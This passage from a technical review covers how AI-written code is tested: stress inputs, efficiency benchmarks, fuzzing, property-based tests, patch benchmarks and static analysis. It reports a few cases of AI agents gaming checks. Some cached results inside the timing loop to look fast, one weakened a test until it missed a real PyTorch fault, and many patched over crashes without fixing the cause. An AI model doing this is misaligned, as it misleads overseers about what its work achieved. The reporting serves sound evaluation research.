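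The largest inputs the problem allows are a = b = 100 and c = 10,000. They have the solution x = 0, y = 100, which the program reaches almost immediately. With c = 9,999 there is no solution, since $100x + 100y$ is always a multiple of 100, and the search goes on much longer. The slow inputs are therefore those with a particular relation between the three numbers. WEDGE looks for such relations in four steps:

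1. It runs the program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one of which takes far more instructions than the other.
2. A language model sees how often each line ran on both inputs and writes a condition that seems to make the program slow. It adds this condition to the program as an `if` statement.
3. A fuzzer runs the changed program. Because it favours inputs that reach new branches, it now favours inputs that meet the condition. The model also writes the code that changes the inputs, so that most of them stay valid.
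4. Filters remove inputs that break the problem's rules, and WEDGE keeps the ten slowest of the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested WEDGE on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 contest problems. The table gives the slowdown compared with the problems' default tests, measured in instructions:

| Source of the tests | Mean slowdown | Median slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 363× | 1.65× |
| A model asked directly for a test generator | 275× | 1.52× |
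| EvalPerf's method, which scales up the input size | 146× | 1.63× |
| The fuzzer AFL++ alone | 30× | 0.99× |

The gap between the mean and the median shows that a small share of the programs accounts for most of the slowdown. At least half of the programs took no more than 1.65 times as long on WEDGE's inputs as on the default tests. Those programs may have no slower inputs, or the search may have missed them, so the search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. WEDGE is also slow, since it fuzzes each program for an hour.

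Slow inputs also provide better feedback for improving code. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to speed up slow Python programs. The model reduced the number of instructions executed by 31% without any record of where each program spent its time, by 40% with records from the default tests, and by 49% with records from WEDGE's tests.

### Slow translations that pass

Stress tests suit translation between programming languages because the original program shows how fast the translation could be. *TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 translation tasks in C++, Java and Python. A model writes small programs that generate large inputs, since the inputs would be too long for it to write out. The benchmark's software runs reference solutions in all three languages on each input and drops any input on which they crash or give different outputs. It ranks the remaining inputs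 by how much time and memory the solutions use, then shows the model the most effective generators and prompts it to write better ones, for up to five rounds.

The stress tests raised the average running time 8.9-fold, from 0.09 to 0.80 seconds, and peak memory 3.4-fold, from 24 to 83 megabytes. In one task, two models translated a fast method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both translations passed the small tests in 0.02 seconds. With two numbers just above two billion, one still took 0.02 seconds, but the other took 11.2. The second was slow because its model had moved a step out of the loop, and that step was supposed to shrink the numbers in every round.

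Of the translations that passed the correctness tests, 23.5% used more than twice as much time or memory as the best one. That rate is probably higher than in everyday translation work, because Gong and colleagues kept only tasks on which correct translations differed in efficiency. They examined 327 inefficient translations by hand. A changed algorithm caused the inefficiency in only 12% of them. In two-thirds, the model had used a construct that suits the original language but is slow in the new one.

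### Efficiency benchmarks with small inputs

Many efficiency benchmarks reuse tests that were written to check correctness. Le and colleagues examined four of these benchmarks, EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury, with 1,538 Python tasks in total. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one that is supposed to be faster. Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, and the second was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.1%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 77 such results. But chance differences are mostly small, and 92 of the 94 differences were large, so these improvements are probably real.

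They then read the code for 308 of the other tasks. In 99, the "faster" solution contained no change that should affect speed, and in 15 of those it was identical to the ordinary one. In the other 209, the faster solution had real improvements, such as a better algorithm, but the tests were too small to show them.

To check this explanation, they had language models write more demanding tests. These tests revealed a significant difference on 45% to 49% of the 209 tasks with real improvements. They also showed that small inputs had hidden good model-written code as well as bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the ordinary solution on 150 of the 1,538 tasks with the original tests, and on 680 to 698 with the new ones.

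### Noise in timing

Repeated timings of the same code differ slightly because other programs compete for the processor and the contents of its caches vary. With the 12% variation that Kadam cites, detecting a 5% speedup takes about 92 runs of each version, according to the formula for timing leaks. An agent that times its code only once before and once after a change can easily keep a change that had no effect on speed.

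Instruction counts vary far less than running times, so a run or two is usually enough. But they leave out time spent waiting for memory, a disk or another thread, so a program can execute fewer instructions and still take longer. Kadam compared 22 techniques meant to make models write faster code. All 22 reduced running time on EffiBench, but only 9 improved the score on EvalPerf, which counts instructions. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so noise may not explain the whole disagreement.

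Differences between machines add to the problem. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined three benchmarks in which an agent has to speed up a real project. Each task has a reference change, usually by an expert, that made the code faster. Chen and colleagues ran these changes three times on each of four types of cloud machine, and counted the tasks that met the benchmark's own rules every time:

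| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster in every run | Benchmark's own rule met in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |

SWE-Perf did worst, although its timings were the least noisy of the three. Its median reference change reduced running time by only 0.03%, whereas the median reduction on the other two was more than 50%. SWE-Perf uses the projects' existing unit tests as workloads, and these seldom put much load on the code that the expert improved.

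### How well current models do

Kadam finds that stronger models write cleaner and safer code by default, but not faster code. Across thirteen models current in October 2026, success in programming contests correlated at 0.97 with security on BaxBench, but at only 0.22 with efficiency on EvalPerf and 0.15 on Mercury.

But success on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in real repositories, correlated at 0.95 with scores on GSO and 0.98 with scores on SWE-fficiency. The results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different abilities. EvalPerf and Mercury measure the speed of the code a model writes to solve a small problem, while GSO and SWE-fficiency measure how well an agent speeds up existing code. The small inputs that Le and colleagues found in EvalPerf and Mercury may also hide some differences between models. A developer who wants fast code from a strong model should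 therefore ask for speed and supply a demanding workload.

GSO counts a task as solved only if the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup and combines the ratios with a harmonic mean. Chen and colleagues collected the public results up to April 2026, so newer models are missing:

| Model | GSO, tasks solved | SWE-fficiency, official score | SWE-fficiency, median ratio |
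|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 |

Claude Opus 4.6 achieves less than a sixth of the expert speedup by the official SWE-fficiency score, but slightly exceeds the expert speedup on the median task. The two results differ because the official score is a harmonic mean, which gives enormous weight to very low values. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks but achieved only 0.001 of the expert speedup on the last one would score 0.33. Among the models that Chen and colleagues compared, the ten worst tasks made up 59% to 83% of the score's total weight. The score may suit a team for which one severe slowdown is a disaster, but it is a poor measure of ordinary performance.

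On 384 of the 450 tasks that gave stable results on every machine, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the experts' reference for speed. Better feedback improves a single agent's results. Kadam's review includes PerfAgent, which gives a model a summary of where the program spends its time and repeatedly prompts it to improve the code further. PerfAgent raised GPT-5.1's score on GSO from 19.6% to 39.2%. That figure excludes solutions that exploit the measurement. Some agents had stored the results of a calculation inside the loop that timed it, so repeated runs looked fast.

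All these scores come from fixed workloads. An agent can make a program twice as fast on the benchmark's inputs and still leave in a regular expression that takes exponential time on other inputs.

### Proving a bound

Covering every input takes a proof. The job queue offers a small example. One common way to build a queue uses two lists:

```python
def submit(job):
    back.append(job)

def take():
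    if not front:
        while back:
            front.append(back.pop())
    return front.pop()
```

New jobs go into `back`. When `front` is empty, `take` moves all the jobs from `back` to `front`, reversing their order so that the oldest comes out first. If 10,000 jobs are waiting in `back`, a single call may have to move all of them. Such slow calls can't happen often, so the number of steps needed to take $n$ jobs grows more slowly than $n^2$.

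Count one step for adding a job, one for moving it and one for taking it out. Now let each submission pay $s$ credits in advance, of which $p$ stay with the job while it is in `back` and $q$ while it is in `front`. The credits cover all the work if

$$s \ge 1 + p, \qquad p \ge 1 + q, \qquad q \ge 1.$$

The three conditions account for the steps of adding, moving and taking out a job. Their smallest solution is $q = 1$, $p = 2$ and $s = 3$, so n submissions, with any number of successful calls to `take` in between, need at most 3n steps in total. This amortised bound limits the total rather than the steps in each call, so it wouldn't guarantee that every worker gets a job within a millisecond.

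Resource Aware ML, an analyser for a subset of OCaml, automates this argument. It treats the credits per element as part of a list's type, derives inequalities like the three above from the code, and passes them to a linear programming solver. It works best on functional programs over lists and trees, and finds bounds polynomial in their sizes.

Other tools derive cost recurrences, equations that express a program's resource use on one input in terms of its use on smaller ones, like the formula for $T(n)$. COSTA does this for Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run. It computes how each loop or call changes the sizes of the data, writes down the recurrence, and looks for a formula that bounds its solution. Someone has to supply the resource use of any library call whose code isn't available.

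Neither method gives a time in seconds. Makers of aircraft and cars need one, because a controller that reacts too late is as bad as one whose software crashes. Tools for worst-case execution time, such as AbsInt's aiT, analyse the final machine code using a model of one specific processor. They work out the possible paths through the code, find a limit on how many times each loop can run or use one supplied by the developer, and calculate how many clock cycles each stretch of code can take with the least favourable cache contents. Then they look for the path that takes the most cycles.

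The result is never too low if the processor model and the developer's limits are correct, but it may be much too high. Suppose a loop runs at most 100 times, and each iteration takes 40 cycles on one branch and 70 on the other. The tool reports 7,000 cycles. If the slower branch can run only once, the true maximum is 4,030. The method suits small embedded programs without recursion or dynamic memory, and it is much harder to apply to processors whose cores compete for shared memory.

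None of these tools suits a Python service that calls many libraries, but its developer can still choose parts with known bounds. For example, the regular-expression library RE2 tracks all the positions in the pattern that the text so far could have reached, instead of trying them one after another. For a fixed pattern, its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of the text. An even simpler fix in this case is to use `^a+$`, which accepts the same titles as the original pattern and doesn't have its problem.

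### Memory that grows for hours

A memory leak can be too small to show up in a short test. If the job queue never clears its list of finished jobs and each entry takes two kilobytes, a test with 10,000 jobs adds 20 megabytes and may easily stay under the 200-megabyte limit. With the same leak, a service that handles 100 jobs a second loses 200 kilobytes a second and uses up eight gigabytes of spare memory in about 11 hours.

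A better test measures memory growth instead of peak memory. It submits 10,000 jobs, waits until the queue is empty, runs the garbage collector and records the memory in use, then repeats this several times. If memory depends only on the waiting jobs, the readings should be about equal, while the leak adds 20 megabytes each round. The first few readings may rise for harmless reasons, such as a cache that is still filling, so the test should ignore them. Comparing lists of the objects in memory after two different rounds shows which kind has multiplied.

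Leak detectors for C and C++ usually look for memory that the program can no longer reach. They wouldn't report the finished jobs, because the queue still has a list that points to them. A garbage collector keeps them for the same reason. Only someone who knows that the service will never use these records again can call them a leak, so the test needs a requirement such as "memory returns to its earlier level when the queue is empty".

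The repeated test also works only if the workload triggers the leak. If the queue deletes its record when a job succeeds but not when a job fails, a thousand rounds of successful jobs will show no growth. An agent can improve its chances of finding the leak by including failed jobs, cancelled jobs and lost connections in every round. For events tied to the calendar, such as a nightly report, it can replace the system clock with a simulated one and run through a month of nights in a few minutes.

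## Trials of fuzzing and stronger tests

An agent that tests its document converter on three sample files learns how it handles only those three inputs. A fuzzer can run the converter on a thousand generated files every second and detect crashes or failed assertions. Fuzzers usually search for inputs that reach new code, but some search for slow inputs, and some schedulers search for bad interleavings in a similar way.

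### Coverage-guided fuzzing

The developer first compiles the program with extra instructions that record which branches each run takes. The fuzzer then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an input from a pool. At the start the pool holds only a few seed inputs, such as small valid documents.
2. It mutates the input at random, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a block or repeating one.
3. It runs the program on the result and saves the input for the developer if the program crashes.
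4. If the run reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, it adds the new input to the pool. Otherwise it discards it.

The pool lets the fuzzer build a rare input in small steps. Suppose the converter accepts only files that begin with `DOC1` and checks the four characters one at a time. Four random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries. But an input with a correct first character reaches the second comparison, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. If each mutation sets one of the four bytes to a random value, the next correct character takes about 1,024 tries on average, and the whole header about 4,100. This advantage disappears if the program compares all four characters at once, which is one reason to start from valid seeds.

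Crashes alone are a weak test of correctness, because a C program that reads one byte past the end of an array usually gets whatever is stored there and keeps running. Developers therefore combine fuzzing with a sanitizer, which adds checks to the program and stops it at the first violation. AddressSanitizer, the best-known one, records which memory the program may use, puts forbidden zones around each block, and checks every read and write. It also catches uses of memory the program has already released, but it can miss an access that jumps over a forbidden zone and lands in another valid block.

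Python checks array bounds itself, so in the job queue a sanitizer would mainly help with libraries written in C. It wouldn't flag it when `save_result` writes to `../bob/report.pdf`, because that involves no memory error.

### Testing without an expected output

Nobody has written down the correct PDF for a document that a fuzzer has just made up. Property-based testing replaces the expected output with a statement that must hold for all valid inputs:

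$$\forall x:\ \mathit{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the program, $\mathit{pre}(x)$ means that the input $x$ is valid, and $P$ is the property. A generator draws inputs and an oracle checks $P$ on each. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default and shrinks a failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

Suppose the job queue saves the names of waiting documents so that it can restore them after a restart. A natural property is that decoding an encoded list returns the original:

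```python
def encode(names):
    return ",".join(names)

def decode(text):
    return text.split(",")

@given(st.lists(st.text()))
def test_round_trip(names):
    assert decode(encode(names)) == names
```

An ordinary test with `["a.pdf", "b.pdf"]` passes. The property fails for the empty list, which comes back as a list with one empty name, and for `["a,b.pdf"]`, which comes back as two names. If the agent switches to JSON, a standard text format for data, the property holds for every list.

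But suppose the requirements also call for encryption, and the agent leaves it out of both functions. Every list still comes back unchanged, so the test passes even though the names are stored on disk unencrypted. A round-trip test can't catch a mistake in `encode` that `decode` undoes.

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and compares the results. The second implementation can be another program, another function or another mode of the same program. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent queried the database PostgreSQL for the first value in a range of rows and for a list of all values in that range. The list contained a value, but the function for the first value returned nothing.

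Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the same program on inputs that differ in a known way. For example, a scheduler should treat the setting `@weekly` exactly like `0 0 * * 0`, because its manual says the two are equivalent. This method doesn't catch an error that affects both results equally.

A difference also doesn't show which result is wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests with the developers' own fixes, and found different behaviour in 29.6% of them (260 of 877, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). A manual review of 77 of these patches found that 22 were wrong and 4 were correct, but the reviewers couldn't decide about the other 51. Some generated tests use inputs for which the right result is unclear, and others pick up side effects of the developers'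 fix.

### Agents that write properties

A model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in its code and in the expected outputs of its tests. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) argues that testing properties the code must satisfy reduces this risk because properties rely on simpler, independent logic. For example, it is easier to state that encoding and then decoding a list must return the original list than to work out the encoded text by hand.

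In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, wrote properties, ran them, and decided which failures to report. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of its 984 reports, drawn from the 80% that a model had rated highest, and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% were worth reporting to the maintainers. At \$5.56 per report, each real bug cost about \$10 to find, though a smaller share of the lowest-rated reports probably described real bugs.

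One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. A function that should never return negative random numbers sometimes did, because of rounding errors, and the maintainers merged a fix. In another package, the agent found that the function `easter()` sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar.

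Naziri and colleagues tested a similar agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including machine learning libraries, databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports. By the time of publication, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest were pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones.

The low number of rejections depended on heavy filtering. For the bug reports, a model first discarded likely false alarms, and then the researchers read and reproduced each remaining candidate. In a separate sample of 30 raw test failures, only 9 were real faults, so an agent that receives raw failures as feedback would spend much of its time on incorrect tests. An agent may also revise a test until it no longer detects a real fault. In one session, the agent reported a real failure in the library PyTorch, but the final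 version of its test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure.

Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The others were wrong results, which a fuzzer without a suitable oracle would have missed. However, in 12 hours on two C compilers, the specialised fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found only 4, with none in common. The agent's tests also reached only 73% to 79% as many branches as MetaMut's, partly because they covered just 30 features of each compiler.

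Some documented behaviour is hard to test because the program's output doesn't reveal it. The job scheduler cronie doesn't show whether it reads a line of its configuration file as a setting or as a job. The agent got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 settings, added the line in question, and checked whether cronie reported an error.

### Agents that write fuzzing harnesses

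Fuzzing a library requires a harness because the library has no main program for the fuzzer to start. The harness is a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments, calls the library's functions in a sensible order and releases the memory afterwards. If the harness breaks the library's rules, for example by using an object before initialising it, the resulting crash looks like a bug in the library. *SAFuzz* (2026) notes that automatically generated harnesses often cause false crashes because they get the input constraints wrong.

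*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which up to 94% of reported crashes were false. The paper's system, QuartetFuzz, uses agents that study the library's rules, write a harness, and try to break it with inputs aimed at its likely mistakes. On 23 projects, it led to 42 bug reports, and maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 of them and rejected 2. The checks also stopped 44 crashes caused by the new harnesses.

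Faulty harnesses can hide real bugs as well as report false ones. Sheng and colleagues used the same checks on 586 harnesses that open-source projects already relied on. They found 53 faults, and maintainers confirmed 45 of them. After repairs, fuzzing exposed two bugs that the faulty harnesses had hidden. One, more than 25 years old, was a read past the end of an array in the encryption library OpenSSL. When fuzzing finds no bugs, that is therefore weak evidence that the code has none, unless someone has checked that the harness reaches that code.

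### Patches that stop one crash

A crashing input from a fuzzer seems like ideal feedback for an agent, which can change the code until the crash goes away. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark from Meta, tests how far this feedback can be trusted. It contains 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers found in C and C++ projects, each with a crashing input and the developers' fix. A patch goes through three checks:

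1. The program must compile and no longer crash on the original input. The patching system can use this check while it works.
2. The patched program must survive ten more minutes of fuzzing.
3. On inputs from fuzzing, its variables and return values must match those of the program with the real fix.

Meta ran a simple patching system on 113 of the easier cases, using several models from early 2025 or before. About 60% of the patches passed the first check by stopping the original crash, but only 5% to 11% passed all three checks. At least four out of five patches that stopped the crash therefore failed a later check.

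Security experts also reviewed 44 patches by the model Llama 4 Maverick that had passed ten minutes of extra fuzzing, and accepted only 5. The comparison with the real fix had rejected 32 of the 39 patches the experts rejected and none of the 5 they accepted. Fuzzing may have missed the 39 because they changed what the program does without making it crash.

Models from 2026 do much better, but a large gap remains. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 C and C++ tasks in *PatchBench*. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code so that agents couldn't just reproduce a published fix. A task counted as solved only if the patch stopped the original crash and related ones, gave the same output as a reference fix on harmless inputs, and passed the project's unit tests.

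| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

If models were ranked by the crash check alone, GPT-5 would be far above Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though Gemini solved slightly more tasks. Shen and colleagues chose only vulnerabilities whose real fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary bugs. Raising the spending limit from \$5 to \$25 per task improved Codex's result only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so money wasn't the main obstacle.

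Most commonly, agents failed by adding a check where the program crashed instead of fixing the code that caused the crash. In an example from an older benchmark, the compiler of mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, used the wrong limit to determine whether to pack a call's arguments into an array. As a result, mruby's virtual machine treated an ordinary value as an array and crashed. The developers corrected the limit, but an agent instead added a check just before the crash. The original input no longer crashed the program, but the compiler still produced wrong code, and a similar operation on an array still caused an invalid read.

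A patch can also stop the crash by refusing valid inputs. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from PHP, where `range(9.9, [])` crashed. A patch that rejects all arguments of mixed types stops this crash and passes the old tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept. On 112 real bugs, 77.7% of Claude Sonnet 4's patches stopped the crash, but only 43.8% passed the test the developers had added with their own fix. For Claude Opus 4.7, the shares were 90.2% and 60.7%. Training on the crash check alone would reward many patches that fail the developers' test.

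### Reaching a fault and noticing it

Teams often judge a test suite by a coverage criterion. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways. Mutation testing makes many small changes to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counts how many change a test's result.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied how well these criteria work when models write both the code and the tests. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 Python programs, half of them from deliberately vague descriptions. Of the 233,300 programs, 73,785 behaved differently from a reference solution. The researchers dropped every fault that at least a quarter of the available tests exposed and kept only the fault that was hardest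 to expose for each model and task, which left 6,066 faults.

They then simulated a tester who selects tests by one criterion. The tester draws model-written tests at random, keeps each one that raises coverage, and stops when the selected tests cover as much as the whole collection. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and criterion. On average, the selected tests made the faulty program behave differently from the reference for 32.9% of the faults with statement coverage, 38.9% with branch coverage and 32.2% with mutation testing. But an assertion caught the difference for only 1% to 2% of the faults.

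The tests had run many pieces of faulty code without detecting the faults, probably because a model that reads faulty code while writing tests tends to treat the code's behaviour as correct. In the earlier example, the model might see that `decode("")` returns a list with one empty name and write an assertion that requires that result.

Hamidi and colleagues therefore hid the code and had models write new assertions from the task descriptions. For the suites chosen by mutation testing, the average detection rate rose from 1.8% to 8.5%. The best result for any model and benchmark was 28.6%, so even the improved suites missed more than 70% of these faults. Oddly, the results for suites chosen by statement or branch coverage didn't change, although better assertions should help any suite that reaches a fault.

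The rates would be higher for ordinary faults, since the study left out the easy ones, and stronger models might write better assertions. But the tests reached more faults than they caught, which suggests that an agent with high coverage should improve its assertions before adding more inputs.

### Estimating what a campaign has not seen

A fuzzing campaign can run for days without finding a crash. To estimate how much it may still be missing, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method that ecologists use for species they haven't yet seen. Each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the program, counts as a species. If the fuzzer has run $n$ inputs and $f_1$ behaviours have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about

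$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If the $n$ inputs had arrived in random order, the last one would have shown something new only if no other input showed the same behaviour. This is true of exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ inputs, which explains the formula.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

| Running time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input shows a new path |
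|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 1 in 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1 in 1.3 million |

At about 1,450 inputs a second, the fuzzer would find a new path every minute and a half after 12 hours of fuzzing, and every 15 minutes after 24 hours. This estimate is much steadier than the time since the last discovery, which can change by a factor of thousands within seconds.

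If every crash counts as a new behaviour, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a first crash. For crashes alone, the 3/N rule gives a smaller upper limit here, about one in 42 million after 24 hours. The path-based estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue fuzzing, because it shows how often the program still does something new.

Both calculations assume independent inputs from a fixed distribution, but every new entry in a coverage-guided fuzzer's pool changes what it tries next. Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as campaigns went on, but they can miss sudden progress. After ten minutes on libjpeg-turbo, a related formula predicted that AFL would cover 71.7% of the statements by the 15th minute, but AFL covered 83.3%. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) treats it as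 an open question whether estimates of the total coverage a fuzzer can reach are reliable.

The result also applies only to inputs this fuzzer can generate from its seeds. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a no more efficient fuzzer finds a vulnerability that testing missed.

### Giving a fuzzer something to check

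Naziri and colleagues suggest combining fuzzers, which are good at producing inputs, with agents, which can find properties to test in a program's documentation. For `save_result`, a useful property would be that saving Alice's document changes nothing outside her folder. The input generator also matters, because random text almost never contains a meaningful path. If the generator instead joins random pieces from `..`, `/`, `bob` and `report.pdf`, one in 64 three-piece names is `../report.pdf`, which lands outside the folder.

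In the job queue, fuzzing would help most with the document converter, which reads files from strangers and probably relies on C libraries. It can find rare malformed documents and memory errors that nobody would think to write a test for. Like other tests, it can't show that no errors remain or that every conversion finishes. If the converter sometimes puts Alice's text into Bob's PDF, the fuzzer won't report it unless it also checks a property specifying whose text belongs in the file.

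## Trials of static analysis in the loop and in training

A fuzzer runs the program on one input at a time, so it always leaves most possible inputs untried. A static analyser reads the code without running it and works out which values each variable could have in any run. Its conclusions can therefore cover inputs that nobody thought of.

### Intervals in place of values

Suppose the job queue's web page shows progress with 11 images, numbered 0 to 10, and quick jobs use only every second image:

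```python
def last_image(quick):
    if quick:
        step = 2
    else:
        step = 1
    i = 0
    while i < 10:
        i = i + step
    return IMAGES[i]
```

In a real run, each variable has one value at a time. An interval analysis instead gives it an abstract value, a range such as [0, 10] that stands for all the numbers from 0 to 10.

At the `if`, the analyser follows both branches and gets [2, 2] for `step` in one and [1, 1] in the other. Where the branches meet, it joins these ranges into the smallest range that contains both, [1, 2].

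At the top of the loop, `i` starts as [0, 0]. The first pass adds 1 or 2, which gives [1, 2], and joining this with the starting value gives [0, 2]. The next four passes widen the range to [0, 4], [0, 6], [0, 8] and [0, 10]. In the sixth pass, only values up to 9 can enter the loop body, so the largest result is 11 and the range becomes [0, 11]. The seventh pass changes nothing, so the analyser has reached a fixed point and can stop.

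This range covers every run, however many rounds it takes, because `i` starts inside the range and any round that begins with `i` inside it also ends with `i` inside it. The range is therefore an invariant, and the analyser found it without help.

The loop ends only when `i` is at least 10, so afterwards `i` is in [10, 11]. There is no image 11, so the analyser warns that the program may read past the end of the list. In fact, `i` is always 10. The join lost the information that `step` stays the same throughout a run, so the analyser has to allow for a run that reaches 9 in steps of 1 and then adds 2. With 12 images, the analyser would give no warning, which would prove that the index is always valid.

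If the loop ran to a million, the analysis would take about half a million passes. Analysers avoid this with widening, which means replacing a bound with infinity when it keeps growing. Another pass that takes the loop condition into account can often lower the bound again, and in the example it turns [0, ∞) back into [0, 11]. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory of such methods, abstract interpretation, in the 1970s.

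### Following user input into a database query

Many security scanners use an even simpler set of abstract values: "tainted" for data that an outsider may control and "clean" for everything else. Joining the two gives "tainted". Suppose an agent adds a search function to the job queue:

```python
def find_jobs(db, user, request):
    title = request.args["title"]
    query = (f"SELECT id FROM jobs WHERE owner = {user.id} "
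             f"AND title = '{title}'")
    return db.execute(query)
```

A test that searches for `report` gets the right list. But if Bob searches for `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after `x` ends the title early and the rest becomes part of the query. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every user's jobs. This attack is called SQL injection because the query is written in SQL.

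Taint analysis finds the flaw in three steps:

1. `request.args` is on the analyser's list of sources, so `title` is tainted.
2. The code builds `query` from `title`, so `query` is tainted too.
3. `db.execute` is on the list of sinks, where tainted data can do harm. The data reached it without passing through a sanitiser, a step that makes it harmless, so the analyser reports the line.

The usual repair is a parameterised query:

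```python
db.execute("SELECT id FROM jobs WHERE owner = ? AND title = ?",
           (user.id, title))
```

The database now receives the command and the values separately, so no title can change the command. The command is a fixed string, which the analyser treats as clean.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind for 18 types of weakness. It first rewrites the program so that each assignment creates a new variable, which makes it easy to trace where a value came from. It doesn't distinguish between calls to the same function, but it was precise enough for the short, self-contained programs they studied.

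The same method would flag `save_result`, where a user's file name reaches `open`. But an analyser that accepts any check for `..` as a sanitiser would accept the faulty repair that lets `/srv/bob/report.pdf` through.

### False positives and false negatives

An analyser gives a false positive when it warns about a fault the code doesn't have, as in the warning about image 11, and a false negative when it misses a fault the code does have. A sound analyser has no false negatives for the property it checks. As with halting, no analyser can finish on every program and avoid both kinds of error.

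An analyzer could avoid the false alarm by following the two branches of `last_image` separately to the end, but 30 such choices in a row would create about a billion paths to check.

Soundness is also hard to achieve for everyday code. A Python program can choose a function by name while it runs, or call a C library whose source is unavailable. A sound analyser has to assume that such a call could change almost anything, so it gives many false warnings. Developers who see mostly false warnings stop reading them. Most industrial scanners therefore skip code they can't analyse and report patterns that are likely to be real faults, so a clean scan doesn't show whether the skipped code has faults.

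Analysers that give up soundness still raise false alarms. Kadam cites a study in which one scanner for C and C++ issued warnings on 52% of the changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of those warnings were irrelevant. In another, GitHub's analyser CodeQL detected only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java. Results also differ between scanners. On the same generated code, the Python scanner Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs, while CodeQL flagged 9% to 17%.

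### Concurrency bugs without a schedule

Even an unsound scanner can find faults that are very hard to trigger. In *GPT-5.5’s biggest blind spot*, Carlsen-Phelan describes three patterns of such faults in Java code written by language models.

One example is double-checked locking. A program creates a shared object when a thread first needs it, and to avoid taking a lock every time, each thread checks without the lock whether the object exists. But Java allows one thread to see the new object before another has finished filling in its fields, so a thread can skip the lock and use a half-built object. Even a controlled scheduler such as Fray would miss this if it only changed the order of the threads' steps, because in the program's own order the object is complete before it becomes visible. A static rule can catch the bug by recognising the pattern in the source code.

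The second pattern is using a value such as `Boolean.FALSE` as a lock. Java keeps a single copy of it for the whole program, so unrelated pieces of code wait for each other. The third is a thread sleeping while it holds a lock. If a worker in the job queue did this while waiting for a job, no other thread could add one, and the worker would wait forever.

The rate of such patterns varies widely by model. Carlsen-Phelan gives 470 per million lines for GPT-5.2 at high effort, 170 for GPT-5.5 and 69 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. These figures are counts of rule matches in SonarQube, an analyser that Carlsen-Phelan's employer sells, so they may include false alarms.

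### Warnings as feedback

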